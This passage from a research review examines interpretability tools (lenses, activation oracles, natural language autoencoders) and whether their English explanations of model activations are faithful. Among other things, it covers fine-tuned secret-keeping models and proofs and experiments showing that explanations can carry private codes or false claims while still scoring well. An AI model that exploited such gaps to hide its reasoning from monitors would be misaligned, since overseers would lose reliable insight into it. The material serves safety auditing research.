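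The character count described at the start of this section is one such case. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eleven passages with regular line breaks. When the model continued a passage, it broke the lines in about the right places, but almost no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When they asked it how long a line was, numbers appeared at twenty positions in one passage, and the model answered "46". Swapping the J-lens vectors of numbers in the forties with those of numbers in the sixties changed this answer to "65". The same swap did not change where the model broke lines when it was only continuing the text.

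The same thing happened with grammar. A model can predict that an adjective comes next without "adjective" appearing in the lens, but the word appears once the model is asked for the part of speech. In both cases, the content can be put into ordinary English, and the model can make it available for speech when a task requires it. Its absence from the J-lens doesn't show that the model lacks it or that nobody could describe it. A probe or an NLA reads the whole activation, so in principle it could pick up the count even while the model was only continuing the text.

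Dehaene and Naccache note that scientists use reportability to study conscious content in people too, and that people can report some steps of slow, deliberate reasoning but often invent explanations of how they reached a decision. They suspect that language models have a similar problem, though they consider the evidence incomplete. They cite earlier work at Anthropic in which a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them. A model may therefore be able to name a concept it is using but be wrong about how it used it.

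### What the lens misses

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can identify only concepts that fit into a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as the separate tokens "prompt" and "injection", and "blackmail" appears as "black". A person has to infer the full concept. The lens also returns a list of tokens without the relations between them. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show whether the model is representing a spider with eight legs or eight spiders. In roughly the first third of the layers, the results are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers hold no reportable content or the lens can't detect it. They also can't make sense of some lists from later layers.

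They partly solved the single-token problem with a *template lens*. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote passages that naturally led up to the word and stopped just before it. The researchers averaged the model's activations at the end of these passages and compared that average with the average for all words:

$$t_w = (\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w-\mu)$$

Here $\mu_w$ is the average activation before word $w$, $\mu$ is the average over all words, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. This direction distinguishes contexts where the model is about to produce $w$ from other contexts. The template lens returned "blackmail" where the J-lens returned only "black", and it worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens. However, someone has to choose the vocabulary in advance, and like the tuned lens,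 it sometimes skips intermediate steps and gives the answer.

An *oracle lens* avoids the fixed vocabulary by training one model to propose short phrases and another to map each phrase to a direction. It is separate from the activation oracles described earlier. When a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller, the phrases included "this dosage be toxic and". The J-lens lists couldn't have shown what was toxic. The units available to a reading method strongly affect what it can express, even when the activations are the same.

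### A concept the reader does not voice

Activation oracles can answer in whole sentences rather than single tokens, but they can still fail to name a concept that is present in the activations and has a common English name. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) showed this with planted-secret models, which are trained to hold a known fact without stating it. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B on a word-guessing game, giving each copy one of five secret words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Some copies learned to give clues without saying the word, and others learned to refuse any request for it.

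The researchers then trained activation oracles on the same tasks, changing only the model that supplied the activations. One oracle learned from activations from the original Qwen3-8B, and the others each learned from those of a model with a secret word. At test time, each oracle received activations from layer 18 of a secret-word model and had to answer, "What is the secret word in this text?"

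One might expect an oracle trained on the "leaf" model to be especially good at finding "leaf". It was especially bad at it. These are the results for the clue-giving models that trained only on the game, averaged over words and types of prompt:

| Source of the oracle's training activations | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
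| Model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The differences were smaller for models that had learned to refuse, which were harder for every oracle. Each oracle's blind spot was its own training word. When Bersia and Gaintseva trained a model with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

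They also used probes on a late layer of the oracles. When the models were giving clues, the probes identified the secret word about 93 percent of the time in the fine-tuned oracles and 94 percent in the original one, compared with 20 percent for guessing. But when they applied the logit lens to the same layer, "leaf" had a median rank of 3 in the original oracle and 8,788 in the "leaf" oracle. Removing the oracles' fine-tuning from their early layers didn't help and sometimes made the results worse. Removing it from layers 18 to 23 restored the secret word's probability the most. The information seems to enter the oracle but get lost before it answers.

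The probe results are weaker evidence than they look, because the training and test examples came from the same few fine-tuned models, so a probe could learn to recognise the model instead of the word. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge this for their probes on the target models' activations, and the same concern applies to the probes inside the oracles. The original oracle could usually name the content, which is better evidence that it was present. The study covers only five words and one base model, so it is unclear how common such blind spots are.

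Bersia and Gaintseva don't identify the computation responsible. A plausible explanation is that the secret word leaves a trace in nearly all of an oracle's training activations, so it never helps the oracle distinguish between answers, and the oracle learns to ignore it. If so, NLAs may have a similar weakness. The reconstructor can learn to add anything that is constant across activations without being told, so the reconstruction doesn't improve when the verbalizer mentions it. This matters for audits because a goal that training has instilled in a model may be present almost all the time.

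### Whether English is too vague

Even when a reader puts the content into words, its sentence may be too vague to be true or false. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the neuron labels that Bills and colleagues had generated with GPT-4, and concluded that "the explanations often need their own explanations". To check a label, they had to decide exactly which text it covered, such as whether "years between 2000 and 2003" included 2000 and 2003.

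One label reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". If the neuron also responds to question marks, the label is correct only if read broadly. Another mentions "pizza and related food items", which might mean Italian food, pizza ingredients or both. More than 30 percent of the labels contained "related to". Huang and colleagues grant that vagueness helps make language flexible, since people can infer a speaker's meaning from context or ask. But the labelling methods of the time offered no way to ask. Researchers could restrict labels to a more precise kind of English, but people would then need training to read them. Huang and colleagues argue that it may then be better to use an existing formal language, such as a programming language.

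Vague claims are hard to test and less informative, but the examples don't show that English can't express the content. The label's author could have written "responds to periods but not question marks", which is clear. One can also now ask an activation oracle a follow-up question, though its answer would need checking too. Some vagueness may also be accurate, because a sharp boundary would misdescribe a neuron that responds strongly to "pizza", less to "pasta" and slightly to "bread".

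Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, tried a more formal language. It borrows from regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text, and has three basic units:

- A *symbol* matches an exact string, so `[:symbol color:]` matches only "color".
- A *lexeme* matches the forms of a word, so `[:lexeme color:]` also matches "colors" and "coloring".
- A *field* matches a category of meaning, so `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue".

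A pattern can put units in sequence, include alternatives or optional units, and apply only in a certain context, such as politics. For example, `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` matches both "a red rose" and "a daisy". The label about punctuation would have to become either a symbol for the period or a field for sentence-ending punctuation, which would remove the ambiguity.

Boggust and colleagues had a language model describe sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B in this notation and, using two standard methods, in ordinary English. The formal descriptions were about as accurate overall as the English ones and shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 139 and 55 for the two English methods. When the researchers described the same feature again from a different sample of text, they got an identical formal description 33.6 percent of the time, compared with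 12.2 percent and 0 percent for the English methods.

This is an improvement, but the notation still depends on English for the meaning of a field, so someone has to decide whether "golden" belongs to `[:field color:]`. It also describes only text that activates a feature, so it can't express that a model plans to end a line on "rabbit" or suspects a user of lying. Claims like these are a large part of why auditors want explanations in sentences. Consistency doesn't guarantee truth either, since a method could give the same wrong description every time.

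### Unexplained variance and inexpressible content

Finished NLAs typically have an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, so they leave 20 to 40 percent of the variance unexplained. The J-space leaves more than 90 percent unexplained. These figures don't show that the unexplained variance is content that can't be put into words.

The shortfall may come from the reconstructor, which reads the explanations. Reinforcement learning raised the FVE of the Gemma-3-27B NLA from 0.38 to 0.71. The NLA wrote text both before and after this training, so the limits of language can't explain the initial 0.38. Either the verbalizer wrote more useful explanations, the reconstructor made better use of them, or both. Nobody knows how much of the remaining 0.29 could be recovered with more training, longer explanations or a better design.

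Variance is also a poor measure of content. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the lay summary of the J-lens work, says the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of Claude's "overall activity", but *J-Space* warns that variance doesn't translate directly into an amount of information. Suppose activations vary in only two ways. They move by 10 in either direction depending on whether the current line is long or short, and by 1 in a perpendicular direction depending on whether the user is lying. If each possibility is equally common, the variances are 100 and 1. An explanation that mentions only the lie leaves 99 percent of the variance unexplained, even though each fact carries one bit and could be expressed in a short sentence.

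Gurnee and colleagues found that the sparse autoencoder features in the part of an activation outside the J-space are mostly about syntax and low-level bookkeeping, and linguists and programmers have words for much of that. How much language can recover also depends on the units of description. The oracle lens, which uses short phrases, explained an average of 31 percent of the variance in Claude Haiku 4.5's activations. The researchers first rescaled the activations so that every direction varied equally, so this figure can't be compared directly with the J-space's 10 percent. But it does show that language can recover more than single tokens capture.

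Any activation can trivially be put into language by writing out its numbers. For Qwen2.5-7B, that would mean 3,584 numbers, or more than 10,000 digits at three digits each. The activation could be reconstructed nearly perfectly from this text, but a person would learn nothing from it about what the activation represents. The explanation has to be in words a person can understand, and neither high nor low variance shows whether such words exist.

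A good case for inexpressible content would need a state shown to affect what the model does, and repeated failures to describe it by readers with different training and different units. Those failures would have to persist even after people had studied the state and tried to coin a term for it. One possible place to look is in language models that can also generate images, which Gurnee and colleagues predict might develop a visual component to their workspace. Such a model might hold a spatial layout that it could draw much more easily than describe.

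## What recovering the activation from the text proves

Assuming English has words for what an activation holds, the usual evidence that a verbalizer has described it correctly is that the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the text. Dingeto calls this the main criterion that users of NLAs apply.

### The argument from reconstruction

Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. The reconstructor receives the explanation and nothing else about the activation.
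2. It still rebuilds activations far better than it could by always returning the average.
3. The explanation must therefore carry information about the activation.
4. Since the explanation is in English, it carries this information through the meaning of its sentences.
5. Sentences whose meaning singles out an activation must be true of it.

The argument is sound as far as the conclusion that the text carries information about the activation. If the verbalizer wrote the same text every time, or text unrelated to the activation, the reconstructor could do no better than return the average activation, and the FVE would be about 0. Lek and colleagues make this more precise by showing that, for vectors of length one, the verbalizer's reward is equivalent to a log-likelihood, which sets a lower bound on how much information the explanations carry about the activations.

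Recovering the activation from the text doesn't prove that the text is true or that it means to the reconstructor what it means to an English speaker. The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so the reconstructor can learn any regular connection between text and activation, including one that no English speaker would guess. A sentence can also single something out without describing it correctly. Šekrst and Geld compare this to a police line-up, where a witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to pick them out without establishing what the suspect did.

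### Identifying a state without describing it

In Šekrst and Geld's example, a state fires on words like "sorry", supposedly because the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the part of the explanation about "sorry" already gives the reconstructor everything it can use, one could delete the part about bad news, or replace it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the reconstruction would be just as good. One could distinguish these versions with an intervention, but not by comparing how well they reconstruct the activation.

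In practice, a clause about a state's purpose may well affect the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld accept this but point out that the clause then gets credit only for where it moves the vector. A false clause that moves the vector to the same place gets the same credit.

A toy case shows how far this can go. Suppose a model has only two activations, (1, 0) when it reads French and (0, 1) when it reads English, and each occurs half the time. An honest pair and a swapped pair could work as follows:

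| Activation | Honest verbalizer | Swapped verbalizer | Reconstruction by either pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), reading French | "The text is in French" | "The text is in English" | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1), reading English | "The text is in English" | "The text is in French" | (0, 1) |

The average activation is (½, ½), and each activation's squared distance from it is ½. Both pairs reconstruct perfectly, so both have an FVE of 1 − 0/½ = 1, even though every sentence the swapped verbalizer writes is false.

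Denamganaï proves the general result. Let $\sigma$ be any rule that exchanges texts one-to-one, so that no two texts become the same. Apply $\sigma$ to everything the verbalizer writes, and have the reconstructor undo it before reading:

$$(\mathrm{AR}\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ \mathrm{AV}) = \mathrm{AR}\circ \mathrm{AV}$$

Here $\circ$ means "applied after". The output activations are the same as before, so any score that depends only on the inputs and outputs, including the FVE, is unchanged. In the toy case, $\sigma$ swaps the two sentences.

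What a person learns from the text does change. Denamganaï considers a monitor $M$, who reads explanations and tries to rank true accounts of the activation above false ones. If $J_M$ is the monitor's success rate, then

$$J_M(\sigma\circ \mathrm{AV}) = J_{M\circ\sigma}(\mathrm{AV})$$

The left side is the monitor's success with the relabelled text, and the right side is the success of a reader who misinterprets the original text according to $\sigma$. For example, a monitor that reads "English" when the verbalizer means French does as badly as one that reads "French" and thinks it means English. A monitor's success therefore depends on sharing the verbalizer's convention. Since the FVE is the same for every convention, no FVE, however high, guarantees that the monitor will succeed.

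This proof shows only what is possible. Denamganaï notes that reconstruction and usefulness to a monitor may still be correlated among the NLAs that training actually produces. There is some reason to expect this, since the verbalizer starts by imitating Claude's summaries and the KL penalty would discourage a wholesale swap. But then the explanations are faithful because of the starting point and the penalty, so training from a bad starting point should produce unfaithful explanations that still score well on reconstruction.

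### Starting from false statements

An experiment that Denamganaï cites tested this, with the independent retraining on Qwen2.5-7B mentioned earlier as the control. The researchers trained a second NLA in the same way, except that they told Claude to replace its observations about each passage with related nonsense. Given an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

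After training, the researchers collected explanations for 1,000 new passages. Claude Opus 4.8 split them into claims and judged each claim against the passage.

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims true of the passage after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims true of the passage at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

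The two NLAs ended with nearly the same FVE, although one made about ten times as many true claims as the other. Reinforcement learning made the false-start NLA slightly more truthful and the normal one considerably less truthful. The judge could compare claims only with the passage, so a claim it marked false might still be true of the model's computation. The experiment used one small model and few documents. Still, if reconstruction strongly favoured true claims, the false-start NLA's truthfulness should have risen by more than half a percentage point while its FVE doubled.

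The false-start pair is not a pure relabelling of the normal one, because Claude almost always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when it was supposed to lie. The last word contributes a great deal to the reconstruction. Explanations from the open NLAs usually have three paragraphs. The first describes the kind of document, the second quotes and explains the surrounding text, and the third names the final token and suggests what might follow. For the released Gemma-3-12B NLA, deleting the first two paragraphs barely raises the reconstruction error, whereas deleting the third raises it sharply. An NLA whose warm start used only last paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67.

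One test passage about strength training broke off mid-word at "a manual exer". Both NLAs' explanations correctly included the fragment "exer". But the false-start NLA's explanation also wrongly identified the passage as a description of a book, and the normal NLA's added a programme for elderly people with disabilities that wasn't in the passage. An explanation can therefore score highly because of a few correct words about the final token, even when the rest is wrong, including the parts about what the model is doing, which matter most to an auditor.

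Reconstruction training does remove some bad text. In another run, the researchers had Claude end every summary with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to add the sentence, then dropped it within 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. A sentence that never changes takes up space in an explanation of limited length without helping the reconstructor. The same pressure doesn't remove a false sentence that varies with the activation, because the reconstructor can use that variation.

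### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto applied the flip test for grounding to the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA. A language model picked out the specific claims that stood out in each explanation and flipped them one at a time, for example by changing "1519" to "1619" and nothing else. A claim counted as grounded if flipping it made the reconstruction worse by more than the threshold, whether or not the claim was true.

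The edits have to be small. One editing model kept them small only 68 percent of the time. It often rewrote the surrounding text, which made claims look about seven times more grounded than they were. Dingeto therefore used another model, whose edits were valid 99 percent of the time.

The original explanations had an average reconstruction score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. Of 1,517 specific claims, only 2.1 percent were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, compared with 4.2 percent at 0.02 and 1.6 percent at 0.10. Flips that carried no signal rarely changed the score by as much as 0.02, so noise doesn't explain the result.

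The 2 percent figure is a lower bound because the reconstructor can fail to respond to information the activation holds. In a control, Dingeto used a topic known to be present in the activation, and the reconstruction score detected it only 28 percent of the time. If the flip test missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true figure would be about 2.1/0.28 = 7.5 percent. This estimate is rough because the control tested topics instead of specific facts and used a somewhat different procedure. The flip test may also miss a grounded fact that the explanation states twice, because the reconstructor can still use the mention that wasn't flipped.

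Even a corrected figure would be low, largely, it seems, because the activation doesn't contain the details. After correcting for chance, probes recovered specific facts from single activations with about 6 percent accuracy, compared with 18 percent for the general topic. When the verbalizer invents a date that the activation never held, the reconstructor should ignore it, but then the score can't penalize the invention.

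Dingeto also altered whole explanations to see which words the score depends on:

| Change to the explanation | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Mask words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask the content words | 0.04 |

The score thus depends mostly on the overall meaning, which survives a paraphrase, and very little on any one detail.

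Dingeto tried two ways to fix this by rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims. Both raised the measure used in training, but a separate audit of individual claims found no improvement. The verbalizer had mainly learned to merge and rearrange sentences.

The score is even less reliable when someone deliberately chooses false words that keep it high. In Pythia-160M, a small model, replacing a true word with a random false one lowered the score by 0.173. When Dingeto instead searched for the false word that lowered it least, the score fell by only 0.022.

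### Private codes

In the toy case, the reconstruction depended entirely on false sentences. Dingeto found that something similar can arise in ordinary NLA training, in an experiment with small models trained from scratch on 120,000 invented stories. Each story followed a template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto took the activation after the object but before the activity, so it couldn't contain the activity or the ending.

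For a story about Mia, the NLA's explanation scored 0.94, and flipping its claims gave these results:

| Fact | In the story | In the explanation | Drop in score when flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false words and very little on the only true one. "Paint" cannot be a misreading of the activity, because the activity had not yet appeared. Dingeto calls such wording a *private code*. The verbalizer and reconstructor have come to use "market", "mirror" and "paint" as signals for something about the activation, regardless of their English meanings. All five runs with standard training developed such codes, both in the stories and in a second scenario about a marketplace. For the facts involved,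 claims were grounded 30 to 80 percentage points more often than they were true.

To check whether the codes were private, Dingeto trained another reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's output. In the toy case, this reconstructor would have learned that "French" means French and returned the wrong activation every time. In the experiment, the share of coded facts that were grounded fell from between 53 and 89 percent to between 8 and 23 percent. True claims remained grounded, but fewer of them would have been if the new reconstructor had simply been worse. A third reconstructor, trained on differently phrased descriptions, gave nearly the same results.

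These were tiny models with a fixed set of words, so the experiment doesn't show how common private codes are in larger NLAs. Denamganaï looked for such codes in two released NLAs by giving each reconstructor the other NLA's explanations. The reconstructor had to use an explanation to pick the true account of a conversation from near copies with one or two altered claims. Gemma's reconstructor did no worse than Qwen's on explanations from the Qwen2.5-7B NLA. On explanations from the Gemma-3-12B NLA, it did better than Qwen's, at least when the true account kept its original wording. The Gemma NLA therefore seems to have some private conventions, while the Qwen NLA's problem appears to be invented detail.

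### Evidence from paraphrase and deletion

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to generate hypotheses for other methods to check, and they never claimed that their objective forces explanations to be faithful. The objection therefore applies more to people who treat the FVE as proof of faithfulness than to the original paper.

The researchers also tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French, then measuring the FVE again. It fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Rewriting explanations to be coherent, or summarising them in two or three sentences, reduced the FVE substantially. But those changes also removed information, so the larger drop isn't clear evidence of a code.

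Recovering the activation from paraphrased or translated text is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, such as the choice between "big" and "large", but weaker evidence against codes that depend on meaning. If the swapped verbalizer writes "The text is in English" about French text, a paraphrase or a French translation will keep that claim, and a reconstructor that understands French can still return the activation for French text. Testing with an independent reconstructor can reveal such a code.

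Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted individual claims about the input text from explanations by the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. The researchers conclude that the reconstructor partly distinguishes true claims from false ones, though the results were noisy and the deletion test was only a weak check on any single claim.

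Šekrst and Geld attribute the same results to proximity. If the text is about Korean historical records, an explanation that names a Korean chronicle the text doesn't mention still points the reconstructor to roughly the right place. On this view, true claims do best because they tend to be closest. This explains why related false claims help, which would be odd if the reconstructor responded to truth alone. It is also compatible with the original conclusion, since a measure of closeness will favour true claims on average. But it gives no reason to trust the score when a false claim is close to the truth, and such claims are the most likely to mislead an auditor.

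### How explanations change during training

Explanations become more useful as reconstruction improves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five evaluations in which a grader had to use the explanation to recover information that the researchers expected the activation to contain. Scores improved over training for all three Claude NLAs, though some gains were small. Classification accuracy for the Opus 4.6 NLA rose only from 83 to 86 percent. A language model given the original text would probably do well on all five, so the evaluations are mainly useful for comparing NLAs with each other.

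Lek and colleagues used a harder test when they retrained NLAs for three open models. They paired texts that share nearly all their words but give different answers to the same question. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" differ in who lent the book. A language model then answered the question using either the right explanation or the one for the other text. The advantage of the right explanation roughly doubled within a few hundred training updates, so the explanations were conveying more than the general topic.

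Unsupported claims and writing defects increased as the FVE rose. Lek and colleagues combined the two into one index, which correlated with the FVE at 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.90 for Apertus-v1.5-8B and 0.96 for Gemma-3-12B. In one example, the text said that Jonn Hart was a stage name and gave the singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The Qwen NLA's explanation gave "Kristopher Ellis" and "Scott Gellell" instead. A reader would learn from it that the text reveals a person's real name, and perhaps what the surname sounds like, but would get the name wrong.

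Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, whereas true claims in the normal-start run on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 21 to 7.6 percent. The models, judges and training set-ups differed, so it isn't clear why the trends disagree. If better reconstruction required more truthful explanations, one would expect false claims to fall, but none of these studies found that they did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had expected a fall, given the results of their deletion test.

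Further training can even make explanations less useful. Bazzani and Mossing followed twelve training runs on Qwen3-8B, covering four versions of the NLA recipe. Scores on every evaluation improved greatly in the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. Over the next 400 rounds, the reconstruction reward kept rising, but two scores fell. One measured whether explanations revealed the historical period of a book excerpt. The other measured whether they mentioned a plausible technique, such as Vieta's formula, for a maths problem that the model had to answer immediately. Scores for naming a secret word or an injected concept kept improving for most of training. Scores for guessing a blogger's age, or whether a hint had caused a wrong answer, stayed about the same.

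Bazzani and Mossing suggest different causes for these patterns. The activations may contain little information about the blogger's age or the effect of the hint. The historical period and the maths technique must have been recoverable, since earlier explanations mentioned them, but describing them may contribute less to reconstruction than other details. If so, a verbalizer with limited space would learn to leave them out. For secret words and injected concepts, the verbalizer may need more training. An auditor who picks the NLA version with the highest FVE may therefore get one that is worse at the auditor's task.

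### Information that the score misses

Lek and colleagues also prove that a true and informative explanation can fail to improve the best possible reconstruction. Let $H$ be an activation of length one, $z$ an explanation, and $u$ the reconstruction, also of length one. The squared distance between $H$ and $u$ is $2-2H\cdot u$. Averaged over all the activations that could have led to $z$, this becomes $2-2\mu(z)\cdot u$, where $\mu(z)$ is the mean of those activations. The best $u$ points in the direction of the mean, which gives

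$$\min_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert H-u\rVert^2 \mid z\big] = 2-2\lVert\mu(z)\rVert$$

The best expected loss therefore depends only on the mean. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The mean is zero, so the best expected loss is 2. If the activation points left or right, the explanation "horizontal" is true and gives one bit of information by ruling out half the possibilities. But left and right also average to zero, so the best expected loss is still 2 and the verbalizer gets no credit for the explanation.

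An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a copy of the activation with random noise added, and the reconstructor has to remove the noise with the help of the explanation. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" now helps the reconstructor move toward "right". The verbalizer's reward combines the results at many noise levels.

On the same three models, Flow-NLA explanations were about as useful as standard ones. Flow-NLA training kept the rate of unsupported claims near or below its level after the warm start, whereas standard training raised it by up to 11 percentage points. Writing defects still increased, but only about a third as much as with standard training. Lek and colleagues caution that language models judged the explanations and that they ran the two methods differently, which might explain part of the result. The relabelling argument still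 applies, because a reconstructor that undoes the relabelling can remove the noise equally well.

### What a high or low score supports

A high FVE is evidence that the explanations distinguish activations from one another. If the score survives paraphrase, the information doesn't depend on exact wording, and if an independent reconstructor also does well, the verbalizer probably isn't relying on a private code. Even then, the score doesn't show which parts of the text matter. In the couplet about the carrot, a good reconstruction at the line break wouldn't show that the model has a plan, because it might depend on the explanation's mention of "rabbit", of light verse, or only of the line break as the last token.

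Testing each claim separately gives more specific evidence. If changing "rabbit" to "mouse" changes the reconstruction, the reconstructor uses that word, but the word might be part of a code rather than have its ordinary meaning. If the reconstruction stays the same, Šekrst and Geld recommend marking the claim as unverified, though it may still be true.

FVEs from NLAs for different models are hard to compare. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE than the two Haiku NLAs throughout training, yet it did best on four of the five evaluations. Even for a single target model, the FVE doesn't determine how readable the text is. In informal experiments, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed a logarithm from the verbalizer's reward and got much better writing at the same FVE.

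A low score means that this reconstructor couldn't recover much of the activation from this text. That is a reason to suspect that the explanation left something out, but it doesn't show that the explanation is false. When Dingeto gave the Qwen reconstructor the original input text instead of an explanation, the score fell from 0.84 to 0.27. The input text contains no false claims about itself, and together with the target model's weights it determines the activation exactly. The reconstructor did badly partly because it had learned to read explanations in the verbalizer's style.

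How well an activation can be reconstructed also depends on the kind of token. In the Gemma-3-12B NLA, activations at whole words are easy to reconstruct, while those at spaces and punctuation are hard, probably because a space can occur in so many contexts. The couplet's explanation comes from the activation at a line break, so a poor reconstruction there would be weak evidence against it.

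## Whether the text comes from the activation or from somewhere else

Suppose a model processes the sentence "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and a second language model (the reader), given the first model's activations, reports that the speaker comes from Pakistan. The first model may have inferred this, but the report could still have another source. Text elsewhere in the input might mention Pakistan, the question put to the reader might suggest it, or the reader might guess it from the name. In any of these cases, the report would not be evidence of what the first model represents, even if it were correct.

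### Privileged information

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information about a model *privileged* if one can get it by inspecting the model's internal states but not by reading its input or prompting it. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA explanations mentioned Russian before the reply began, and in one case before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Someone who read only the prompt would have expected a reply in English. In contrast, it is not privileged information that the couplet about the carrot is light verse, because anyone who reads the couplet can see that.

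Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, state the condition in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If $t$ is the text, $h(t)$ the activations it produces and $y$ the fact to report, then privileged access requires

$$I(t;y)\ \text{low}, \qquad I(h(t);y)\ \text{high}$$

No fact computed from the activations of a fixed, unmodified model can meet this condition if we take it literally, because someone with the text, the weights and enough computing power could always work out $y$. "Low" has to mean that an observer can't get the fact from the text in practice, so what counts as privileged depends on how capable the observer is.

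Singh and colleagues argue that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. Every computation in a language model uses its activations. A model that labels a film review as positive relies on its internal representation of sentiment, but nobody calls that introspection. Introspection in the strong sense requires a second process that monitors the first.

Singh and colleagues illustrate the gap with a test in which a model must detect injected thoughts, like the "lightning" vector described earlier. The vector doesn't come from the text, so the test requires privileged access by design. Llama-3.1-70B detected a fair share of the added vectors and raised few false alarms. The researchers then left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. The model still often reported that its activations had been tampered with. When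 it could also choose "textual manipulation" as an answer, it performed near chance. It may have detected that something was odd without being able to tell whether the oddness was in its activations or in the prompt.

Similarly, an explanation needs privileged access to give readers any information beyond the transcript, but that access doesn't guarantee accuracy. An explanation that mentions Russian may have such access and still be wrong that the model suspects the user is a Russian speaker.

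### When the input text is enough

Li and colleagues checked whether the tests used in earlier work require privileged information at all. In these tests, the target model processes a snippet such as "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", and the reader has to name the official currency. Other tasks ask for a dish's country, an athlete's sport or position, a product's maker, or a star's constellation. Li and colleagues ran Patchscopes and a reader trained on the LatentQA questions, then gave an ordinary copy of the same model the snippet and the question, with no activations. These are the average accuracies over the six tasks:

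| | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA reader | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

The LatentQA reader beat the text-only baseline on some tasks. With Llama, it named the right sport 84 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the baseline. But the baseline had a larger lead on dishes, at 58 percent to 45 percent.

The readers never saw the snippets, so they must have used the activations. But they may have recovered only the snippet's wording from the activations, then answered as any language model would. To test whether this was possible, Li and colleagues trained a copy of Llama on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct text from layer 15 activations, then had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the reconstructed snippets. With activations from every token, the ordinary Llama averaged 64 percent, the same as the LatentQA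 reader. With only one activation per snippet, the reconstructions were worse, and the procedure matched Patchscopes on about half the tasks.

This doesn't prove that the readers work this way, but their scores can't rule it out. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, call the problem *text inversion* and suspect that the LatentQA training data encourages it. Many of its questions ask for details of a complicated prompt that the activations may not hold, so a reader learns to reconstruct the text or to guess. For their replacement data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a target model's chain of thought in two and writes a question about the second part that is hard to answer from the first part's text but may be answerable from its activations. Changing only this part of the training data raised an oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310,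 where 0 is chance.

Oracles can also beat a text-only baseline. When Bauer and colleagues asked why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last activation. It scored 2.10 when given the last 50 activations, better than Qwen3-8B did with the full text. This score is still low, but text inversion alone probably would not produce it.

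NLAs have the same problem, because quoting the input helps the reconstructor. Bazzani and Mossing trained one reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the input, with no explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. They also built an NLA that reads 12 consecutive activations. Its FVE was about 0.8, and its explanations copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. Much of that FVE could therefore come from quotation. The longer quotations didn't clearly hurt the NLA's scores on the other evaluations.

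### The reader's own knowledge

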